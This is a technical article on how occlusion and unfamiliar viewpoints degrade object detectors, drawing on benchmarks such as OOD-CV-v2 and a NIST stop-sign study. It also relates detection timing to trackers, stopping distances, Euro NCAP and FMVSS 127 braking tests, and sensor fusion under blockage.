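The map of a coffee mug showed lower accuracy when the inside was visible. Such a map only shows which surfaces tend to be in view when the classifier fails. The inside of the mug could cause the errors, or the views that include it could lack something else, such as a clear side profile.

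Leclerc and colleagues held each viewpoint fixed while varying the mixture of water, milk and coffee in the mug. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid from only 20.7% of the viewpoints, so the contents affected the result even when the angle stayed the same. It answered "coffee mug" most often when the mug contained coffee. The mug was a weak test subject, though, because the classifier recognized it in only 13.4% of the images even in simple poses on a white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs.

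A tester could use occlusion to investigate why a detector often misses cars when their roofs are visible. The roof may look unfamiliar to the detector, or the higher viewpoint may make the wheels harder to see. The tester could cover the roof with a plain patch while keeping the high viewpoint. If recall rises, the roof's appearance was probably causing the misses. If recall stays low, the tester could cover the wheels from an ordinary viewpoint, and a similar loss of recall would suggest that the hidden wheels are the cause.

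Leclerc and colleagues also checked their simulated results against real photographs. For each object, they recreated five simulated scenes that the classifier had got right and five that it had got wrong. The classifier's results on the photographs matched those in simulation in 85% of cases. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, which suggests that simulated cars need particular care because their paint is reflective.

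### Pose and occlusion in one benchmark

Researchers have compared occlusion and viewpoint since the early days of neural detectors. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which introduced R-CNN, plotted normalised average precision for the best and worst groups of objects under six characteristics, including both. The gap between the groups depends on how researchers divide the objects. If the most occluded group contains objects that are 90% hidden and the hardest viewpoint group contains ordinary side views, occlusion will appear to harm detection more.

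A more recent benchmark, now also mainly of historical interest, has the same difficulty. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, tested models on ten kinds of object, including cars, buses and bicycles, under conditions absent from the training images. One group of images contains unfamiliar poses and another contains occluded objects. The table gives mAP for two detectors:

| Detector | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar pose | Occlusion |
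|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.6 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| RetinaNet | 43.9 | 33.4 | 16.8 |

Faster R-CNN kept 75% of its score in unfamiliar poses and 25% under occlusion. This does not show that occlusion is more dangerous, because the researchers produced the two conditions differently. For the pose group, they chose real photographs and kept the test poses out of the training data. For the occlusion group, they pasted cut-out animals, plants and people over 40–60% of each object, which also added unnatural edges.

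The pasted cut-outs also covered 20–40% of the objects' surroundings. Unfamiliar surroundings alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 27.0 in a separate group of images, so covering part of the surroundings may have contributed to the low occlusion score.

The researchers also did not match the strength of the two changes. Objects in the occlusion group were 40–60% hidden, but "unfamiliar pose" covers any pose missing from the training data, with no range given in degrees. If the researchers had hidden 10% of each object or used only upside-down vehicles, the two groups could have ranked differently.

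How boxes were scored may have widened the gap. A ResNet-50 classifier kept 70% of its accuracy under occlusion, but its images were already cropped around the object. Faster R-CNN also had to find each object, and it may have lost points for drawing boxes around only the visible part.

The order reverses in another task in the same paper. Zhao and colleagues tested an adapted Faster R-CNN that also estimated each object's orientation, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 30° of the true orientation. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% in familiar conditions to 33.9% under occlusion and 14.6% in unfamiliar poses. Unfamiliar poses naturally do more harm here because the task is to estimate pose.

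Parts of the paper's text do not match its tables. The text says unfamiliar surroundings lower Faster R-CNN's score the most, but its score for occlusion is much lower. That sentence probably dates from the first version of the benchmark, which had no occlusion group (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *OOD-CV*). On objects with unusual shapes, Faster R-CNN scored 61.6 mAP@50 in the first version and 34.9 in the second, but the second scores detection differently, so the results are not comparable.

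### Do pose and occlusion amplify each other?

With an unfamiliar pose and occlusion together, Faster R-CNN scored 5.4. Zhao and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify each other. To test this claim, a reader needs a prediction of the score without amplification. One option is to assume that each change removes the same proportion of the score whether or not the other is present:

40.6 × (30.4/40.6) × (10.0/40.6) ≈ 7.5

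The measured 5.4 is lower, which supports the claim. The drop in points suggests the opposite, because the unfamiliar pose lowers the score by 10.2 points in full view but by only 4.6 when the object is also occluded. That second drop could not exceed 10.0 points, however, because the score under occlusion alone is only 10.0.

The same calculation for the paper's other two tasks gives a clearer result for classification:

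| Task | Both changes, measured | Both changes, predicted from proportions | Points lost to pose in full view | Points lost to pose under occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.4 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Classification | 40.1 | 53.1 | 7.8 | 18.4 |
| Orientation estimation | 24.7 | 30.1 | 17.2 | 16.9 |

For classification, occlusion and an unfamiliar pose together lower the score more than expected under either method. For orientation estimation, the unfamiliar pose lowers the score by about the same number of points with and without occlusion, but with occlusion those points are a larger share of the remaining score.

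Amplification was stronger for other pairs of conditions. Faster R-CNN scored 10.0 with an unfamiliar pose and an unfamiliar texture together, well below the 25.9 predicted from the proportions. With an unfamiliar pose in unfamiliar surroundings, it scored 7.6, compared with a predicted 20.2. Compared with these pairs, the effects of pose and occlusion on detection are fairly close to independent.

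All these comparisons assume that the combined images differ from the others only in having both an unfamiliar pose and occlusion. Zhao and colleagues say they made new groups for the combinations but do not explain how they made the images. If those images also contained smaller objects or busier backgrounds, the score would be low even if the two changes did not amplify each other's effects.

### What data augmentation changed

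Data augmentation alters the training images to make a model more robust. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds on Faster R-CNN. Style transfer repaints the images in artistic textures, and PixMix blends them with abstract pictures such as fractals.

| Training images | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar pose | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40.6 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Style transfer | 41.9 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
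| PixMix | 42.0 | 32.4 | 18.5 |

PixMix raised Faster R-CNN's score by 2.0 points for unfamiliar poses and 8.5 points for occlusion. It also raised the score in familiar conditions by 1.4 points, so most of the gain for unfamiliar poses may reflect a generally better detector. As a percentage of the score in familiar conditions, the score for unfamiliar poses rose only from 75% to 77%, while the score for occlusion rose from 25% to 44%.

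According to the text, augmentation slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar poses in all three tasks, but the table shows an increase for detection with both methods. The statement fits the other two tasks somewhat better. For instance, style transfer lowered the classifier's accuracy in unfamiliar poses from 76.1% to 75.6%.

These results fit the distinction between missing evidence and unfamiliar appearance. Neither method shows the detector a new side of an object, so a large gain on unfamiliar poses would be surprising. Both may make the detector less sensitive to strange textures, including those of pasted animals and plants, but that may help less when an ordinary parked car hides a pedestrian. The gain also varied between detectors. Style transfer raised RetinaNet's occlusion score only from 16.8 to 17.3.

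### Varying both factors in the same scenes

A crossed test combines every chosen occlusion level with every chosen viewpoint and uses the same targets throughout. It can therefore reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. 3DB found an interaction between zoom and background that separate tests of each would have missed. ResNet-18 usually recognized an orange at a zoom factor of two, but failed at that zoom in front of one sunlit mountain scene.

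He crossed occlusion and viewpoint in the 2026 robot study. Besides the view from the fixed camera, the simulator rendered each scene from 24 other positions and selected the one with the most visible target pixels. The table gives the share of scenes in which at least 40 pixels of the target were visible:

| Items in front of the fixed camera | Fixed camera | Best of the 24 positions |
|---|---|---|
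| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 67% | 100% |
| 12 | 12% | 100% |

Increasing the number of items from 3 to 12 lowered visibility by 88 percentage points from the fixed camera but did not change it from the best position. An occlusion level therefore applies only to a particular combination of target, occluder and viewpoint, and a tester has to measure it again whenever the camera moves.

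Grounding DINO's confident detections hid most of this difference. When success was judged by those detections, moving the camera raised the success rate in 12-item scenes by only 8 percentage points, because the detector had already mistaken other items for the target from the fixed camera.

A further experiment measured localization in 40 scenes with an occluded soup can. From the fixed camera, He's system could estimate the can's position in 5% of scenes. With three additional views combined, it could estimate the position in every scene, and was within 10 centimetres in 58% of them. This comparison changes both the viewpoint and the number of images, so it does not isolate the effect of either. The study also does not test whether an unusual angle makes an object harder to detect at the same occlusion level, which a crossed test for driving would need to measure.

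### A crossed test for pedestrians

Recordings from cars are poorly suited to such a test. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) points out that nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset use fixed camera arrangements, while the CARLA simulator can render identical scenes from different ones. A tester could use CARLA as follows:

1. Choose 500 pedestrians, five occlusion levels from 0% to 80%, eight azimuths and three camera heights. This gives 120 images per pedestrian and 60,000 in total.
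2. For each viewpoint, render the pedestrian alone. Then move an occluder in from the same direction until it hides the required share of the pedestrian's pixels in that view.
3. Keep the pedestrian's height in the image constant, so that the turned or occluded pedestrians are not also smaller.
4. Repeat the test with the occluder beside the pedestrian, and with a second copy of the detector trained on all the viewpoints.
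5. Record recall at the car's detection threshold and at one close to zero, using both the full-extent box and a box around the visible part.

Suppose the detector finds 90% of pedestrians who face the camera in full view, 80% who stand side-on in full view, and 60% who face the camera with their legs hidden. If turning the pedestrian side-on always lowers recall by 10 points, recall for side-on pedestrians with hidden legs should be 50%. If it always lowers recall by the same proportion, the figure should be about 53%. A measured recall of 40% would show amplification under either rule, while 51% would show it only under the second. The tester should therefore choose the rule before running the test.

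Measuring an interaction also takes more data than a simple comparison, because it combines the sampling errors of four recall figures. If measured recall in the last group were 40%, the 95% interval for the 10-point interaction would be about ±17 points with 100 separate pedestrians in each of the four groups, and about ±7.5 points with 500 in each. Using the same pedestrians in all four groups usually narrows the interval further.

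A crossed test can show which turns and which levels of occlusion lower recall by the same amount, but it doesn't give a general conversion between degrees and percent occlusion. For example, a 45° turn and 30% occlusion might each lower recall from 90% to 80%. The two changes would then be equally harmful for that detector, those pedestrians and that detection threshold. A detector trained on more side views might tolerate the turn and still lose 10 points to the occlusion, so the tester would have to measure the pair again for each detector.

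## What do the tests say about whether a car will react in time?

Neither kind of test directly measures whether a car will react in time, because a car uses more than one image to decide whether to brake. The detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame and find them in the next, but it has to find them while the car can still stop.

### From single frames to a decision to brake

A car usually has a tracker between the detector and the brakes, which is software that links boxes from successive frames into one moving object. The tracker can wait for several matching boxes before it confirms an object, so that a single false positive does not make the car brake. After that, it can predict the object's position for a few frames if the detector misses it.

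Suppose a camera takes 20 frames per second, and the tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections within ten frames, or half a second. The detector's recall at the pedestrian's occlusion level is 60%. If the detector has an independent 60% chance of finding each pedestrian in each frame, the tracker confirms 98.8% of pedestrians within that half second. But if the detector finds 60% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 40% in none, the tracker confirms only 60%. An occlusion sweep gives the same recall in both cases. Real misses are probably closer to the second case, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and an object such as a parked van hides the same part of the pedestrian in each.

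A tracker's memory also cannot help with an object that the detector has never found. In *CARE*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) used nuScenes to test a detector that relies on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. With a full scan, the detector found 49.4% of all objects within 50 metres, counted over every frame, but only 24.5% of new objects in the first labelled frame they appeared in. Many of these new objects were probably distant or at the edge of the scene, so the gap does not measure occlusion alone.

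### Stopping distance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculates the distance a car needs to stop, in metres:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car needs 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25), the braking distance triples and the total is 50.7 metres.

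The second term is close to the shortest braking distance that friction allows, although the study describes the stop as comfortable. That distance implies a deceleration of about 7.2 m/s², which takes the car from 30 mph to a standstill in under two seconds. A detector that only just meets the 25.8-metre deadline therefore leaves the car needing an emergency stop. A gentler stop at 3 m/s² would need about 43 metres.

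### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

A pedestrian who is 0.5 metres wide from the side and crosses the road at 1.5 m/s takes 0.33 seconds to emerge fully from behind a van. In that time, a car at 50 km/h covers 4.6 metres. If the detector finds the pedestrian when 20% of their body is visible instead of 80%, the car has an extra 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres, in which to react.

To see how much those 2.8 metres matter, suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and passes the van with a gap of 1 metre. From the moment the pedestrian's leading edge appears, the pedestrian's middle has to travel 2.15 metres to reach the middle of the car's path, which takes 1.43 seconds. The table shows how much of this time is left after detection for the car to react and still stop just short of the pedestrian on dry asphalt. In that time, the computer has to process the images, the tracker has to confirm the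 pedestrian and the brakes have to build up pressure.

| Car's speed | Distance from the pedestrian's path at first appearance | Braking distance | Time left if detected at 20% visible | Time left if detected at 80% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 11.9 m | 4.8 m | 0.79 s | 0.59 s |
| 40 km/h | 15.9 m | 8.5 m | 0.60 s | 0.40 s |
| 50 km/h | 19.9 m | 13.3 m | 0.41 s | 0.21 s |
| 60 km/h | 23.9 m | 19.2 m | 0.21 s | 0.01 s |

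A detector that detects pedestrians only when most of the body is visible still leaves over half a second at 30 km/h, but almost no time at 60 km/h. If the tracker needs three consecutive frames at 20 frames per second, that takes another 0.1 seconds after the first detection.

Early detection also reduces the harm when the car cannot stop in time. Assume the car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs 0.5 seconds from detection to full braking. It then hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h if it detects them when they are 20% visible, and at about 28 km/h if it detects them when they are 80% visible.

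These figures are based on a fixed line of sight past the van. The line actually swings outwards as the car approaches, but at 20 metres this adds less than 0.1 metres per second to the rate at which the pedestrian comes into view, which is small compared with the walking speed.

### Five detectors and a hidden stop sign

The NIST study applies its stopping distance to a car that approaches a stop sign at a constant 30 mph in CARLA. It tests five detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR (a faster relative). The detectors date from 2020 to 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method would work equally well with newer models.

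For each image, the researchers set any score below 0.20 to zero and average the five detectors' scores for the sign. The average has to reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance they use for a dry road, and must not drop below 0.75 after that. This requirement is strict, because if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four have to average 0.94. The simulated car does not brake, so "unsafe" in the study means only that the average failed this requirement.

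The first set of simulations contains 972 scenarios, which combine three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four arrangements of objects. One arrangement has nothing near the sign, and two have an ambulance that hides a smaller or larger part of it. The fourth, which the study calls high occlusion, has a fire engine behind the sign that camouflages it but does not hide it, so the four arrangements are not a series of increasing occlusion. A second set of 1,056 scenarios adds more extreme weather, graffiti and other changes to the sign, and further objects, including a tree, a pole, two kinds of bush and a pedestrian.

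A large share of the scenarios met the requirement, but the paper gives no count. It describes individual cases instead:

| Occluder | Conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Where the average reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clear day | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
| Ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Ambulance | Rain at night | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Ambulance | Rain by day | About 0.05 | 11–12 m |
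| Ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog at night | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree | Heavy rain, fog and low sun | About 0.70 | Briefly at 19.55 m, then for good at about 8 m |

In these cases, the ambulance alone delayed recognition until the car was less than 13.55 metres from the sign, and the worst weather delayed it by only another metre or two. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car with a one-second reaction time covers 13.4 metres before it brakes, so it would pass the sign at almost full speed. A car that recognised the sign at 13.55 metres could stop in time only at speeds up to about 31 km/h.

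With the ambulance in the way, a lower threshold would not have helped at 25.55 metres, because the average score there was close to zero. The study does not report how much of the sign was visible at each distance, and the ambulance may have hidden nearly all of it until the car was close. In that case, no detector could have found it in time. With the tree, the sign would have counted as found at 25.55 metres if the threshold had been 0.65, but this would not have solved the problem, because the average score later fell well below 0.75 again. The study does not show which occluder is worst, because it has no clear-weather case with the tree and no separate results for the pole or the bushes.

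The rain cases are also less safe than they appear in the table. The researchers used the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres for all scenarios, although by their own formula a wet road can double it. So a detection that just passed in the rain could still come too late for a real car.

Changing the sign's colour, contrast and texture also caused failures, lowering the average score at 25.55 metres to about 0.40 in clear weather with nothing in front of the sign.

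### The same stop sign on a real road

The NIST researchers also drove a test car towards a real stop sign with a person standing in front of it. A human driver controlled the car, and the detectors analysed the camera images.

At 10 mph, where the stopping distance is about 6 metres, the average score rose above 0.75 at around 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. At 10 metres, it dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15, and it rose above 0.75 again at about 7 metres. The researchers classify this as unsafe because the car could stop braking during the gap. But a tracker could have bridged the gap by keeping the detection for a second or two, since a stop sign does not move and the detectors had already recognized it over some 16 metres.

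At 25 mph (40 km/h), the stopping distance is about 20 metres. The average score stayed near zero as the car went from 39 to 19 metres from the sign, and reached 0.75 only just before 13 metres. All five detectors missed the sign over that range, so combining them did not help, and a tracker would have had no earlier detections to use. With a one-second reaction time, the car would still have been travelling at about 36 km/h when it reached the sign.

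The sign was recognizable at 28 metres in the slow run but only at 13 metres in the fast one. Motion blur or a small difference in where the person stood could have contributed, and one run at each speed is not enough to separate their effects.

### Braking tests with a hidden child

Crash-avoidance tests measure what the whole car does. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates new cars for safety. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a test called "Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Child Obstructed", in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles on the near side of the road. According to MathWorks, which sells simulation software for these scenarios, the 2026–2028 version of the test takes place by day and by night.

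The laboratory records when the car begins to brake and how fast it is travelling if it hits the dummy, but not the detector's bounding boxes. A late stop could therefore come from a missed detection, a tracker that was slow to confirm the object, or slow brakes.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (July 2026) gives the test layout. The dummy starts 4 metres from the point of impact and accelerates over the first metre. Its path is 1 metre in front of the nearer of two parked vehicles, which are 1 metre apart. The larger vehicle is 1 metre from the side of the test car, the same gap as in the example with the van.

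A fixed layout has a weakness, because a manufacturer could tune a car to pass that particular scene. Euro NCAP therefore adds "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard tests. For the hidden child, they include:

- a start 25% closer to the point of impact
- a path between the two parked vehicles, which are then 1.3 metres apart
- the two parked vehicles in reverse order.

Another group of variations puts street furniture in front of an adult dummy, including a street-light pole 23 centimetres thick, a traffic-light pole of 12 centimetres, a sign pole of 7 centimetres, a bin, bollards and parked bicycles. Each pole is 1 to 1.5 metres in front of the dummy's path. From 20 metres away, the three poles would hide at most about 49%, 26% and 15% of the width of a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide. At 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian would take half a second to pass behind the thickest pole. These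 tests therefore cover brief, moderate occlusion of someone the car has probably already detected, which is much easier to handle than a pedestrian first appearing from behind a van.

U.S. rules set a legal minimum instead of a rating. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted FMVSS No. 127, a standard that requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. In one of its tests, a pedestrian crosses the road from behind an obstruction. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024) corrected an error in that test, and NHTSA later delayed the correction's effective date.

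*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test equipment seller 4activeSystems, gives that date as 20 March 2025. It lists a compliance deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small-volume ones. It also says the car has to avoid contact altogether, so a car that slows from 50 to 16 km/h before impact fails, although the pedestrian would be much better off than without any braking.

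### When another sensor helps

A second sensor helps with an occluder only if its line of sight differs from the first sensor's. Suppose a pedestrian's path is 20 metres from a car and 1 metre beyond the corner of a van. Mounting a LiDAR 20 centimetres to the side of the camera shifts the line of sight past the van's corner by only 1 centimetre at the pedestrian's path, so the van hides the pedestrian from both sensors almost equally. But a camera on a lamp post across the road could have a full view of the pedestrian.

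Mounting a sensor elsewhere on the same car can also help, depending on the geometry. In one of Euro NCAP's tests, a cyclist approaches from behind a wall. The wall ends 3.25 metres from the side of the car and is 3.75 metres nearer the car than the cyclist's path is. A windscreen camera 8 metres from that path can see 7.8 metres along it to the side. At that moment, a sensor in the bumper, 2 metres further forward, can see 11.1 metres.

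In *Can You See Me Now?*, Uecker and Zöllner (2024) developed a way to map such blind spots in CARLA. Besides the car's own sensors, they simulate a reference LiDAR at random positions around the car. For every surface point the reference sensor hits, they calculate the distance to the nearest point that the car's own sensors hit. A large distance indicates a blind spot. For a car with one front camera and two rear-facing ones on the mirrors, the map showed large blind spots at ground level in front of the bonnet and behind the car.

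The method is useful for comparing sensor positions, but the reference LiDAR stays close to the car. If a van hides a child from every position around the car, the reference LiDAR's beams do not reach the child either, so the map shows no blind spot there.

Using laser measurements better can help a car detect a pedestrian sooner after they emerge from behind a van, though no number of measurements can penetrate the van itself. Gong and colleagues simulated a LiDAR that can measure only some directions in each scan. A policy that concentrated on previously detected objects aimed few measurements at a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. With 10% of the full number of measurements, the car detected the pedestrian at 11.9 metres and braked in three of five runs. When camera detections also directed the LiDAR, the car detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres and braked in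 all five runs.

In a busier version of the scene, the camera-guided policy detected the pedestrian at 15.1 metres, no later than a full scan did, using 3% of the measurements. The simulation added some artificial errors to perfect camera boxes instead of using a real detector, so the distances are optimistic. No run ended in a collision, even when the car did not brake, so the experiment shows earlier detection and more reliable braking but does not show that they prevented a crash.

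### Blocked sensors

Combining sensors works better against sensor blockage, because mud on the camera leaves the LiDAR's view clear. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested a 3D detector that combines both sensors in a map of the scene from above. They blurred irregular patches of the nuScenes camera images to imitate a dirty or misted lens, and removed a random share of the LiDAR points to imitate fog or heavy rain. The table gives mAP:

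| Sensors used | Both clear | Camera soiled | 90% of LiDAR points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | Not applicable |
| LiDAR only | 64.7 | Not applicable | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Soiling lowered the camera-only system's score by 41%, but the combined system's by only 4%. Adding even a tenth of the LiDAR points raised the score from 35.6 with the camera alone to 50.1. The table does not show that LiDAR blockage is more harmful in general, because the tests did not match the two kinds of damage in strength. The LiDAR-only system still scored 56.9 with 60% of the points removed.

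Removing points at random is also very different from placing a van in front of the sensor, because random removal thins out the points on every object, while a van removes all the points on whatever is behind it.

Detecting an object late can matter as much as missing it. In one example, with 90% of the points removed, the LiDAR-only system missed an object and detected it five samples later, when it was closer. At the dataset's rate of two samples per second, that is a delay of 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance of 27 metres on a dry road.

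Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) introduced Occluded nuScenes in *Descriptor* to test other kinds of blockage. The dataset adds dirt, water, scratches and haze to the camera images and includes software that degrades the radar and LiDAR data. One option removes all LiDAR points within a chosen angle, such as 30° to the front, which is closer to a blocked sensor than random removal is. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 56.6 on clean data to 48.6 on the degraded data. Its clean score in the other study was 68.5, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

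Occluded nuScenes measured image quality on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. Heavy dirt lowered the average by 0.88, and haze lowered it by only 0.07. Yet the camera-only system in the BEVFusion study above lost two fifths of its score under the same kind of haze.

### Interpreting a collision

A car can hit a pedestrian who emerged from behind a vehicle even if the detector worked. In the example with the van, a car travelling faster than about 75 km/h could not stop in time even if it instantly detected the pedestrian and braked. At lower speeds, the car could detect the pedestrian in time but then predict the wrong path or brake too late.

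The NIST study introduces its tests by citing four earlier crashes as examples of perception errors, including one in 2018 in which a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. Its sources are news reports, and one headline says only that officials suspected a Tesla was on Autopilot. The study does not describe any of the four as a collision with someone who stepped out from behind a vehicle, so they are not evidence about this kind of failure.

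To determine whether the detector contributed to a crash, investigators need to compare the recorded images with the car's log of the detector's boxes. A long delay between a pedestrian's first appearance in the images and the first box around that pedestrian suggests that the detector contributed.
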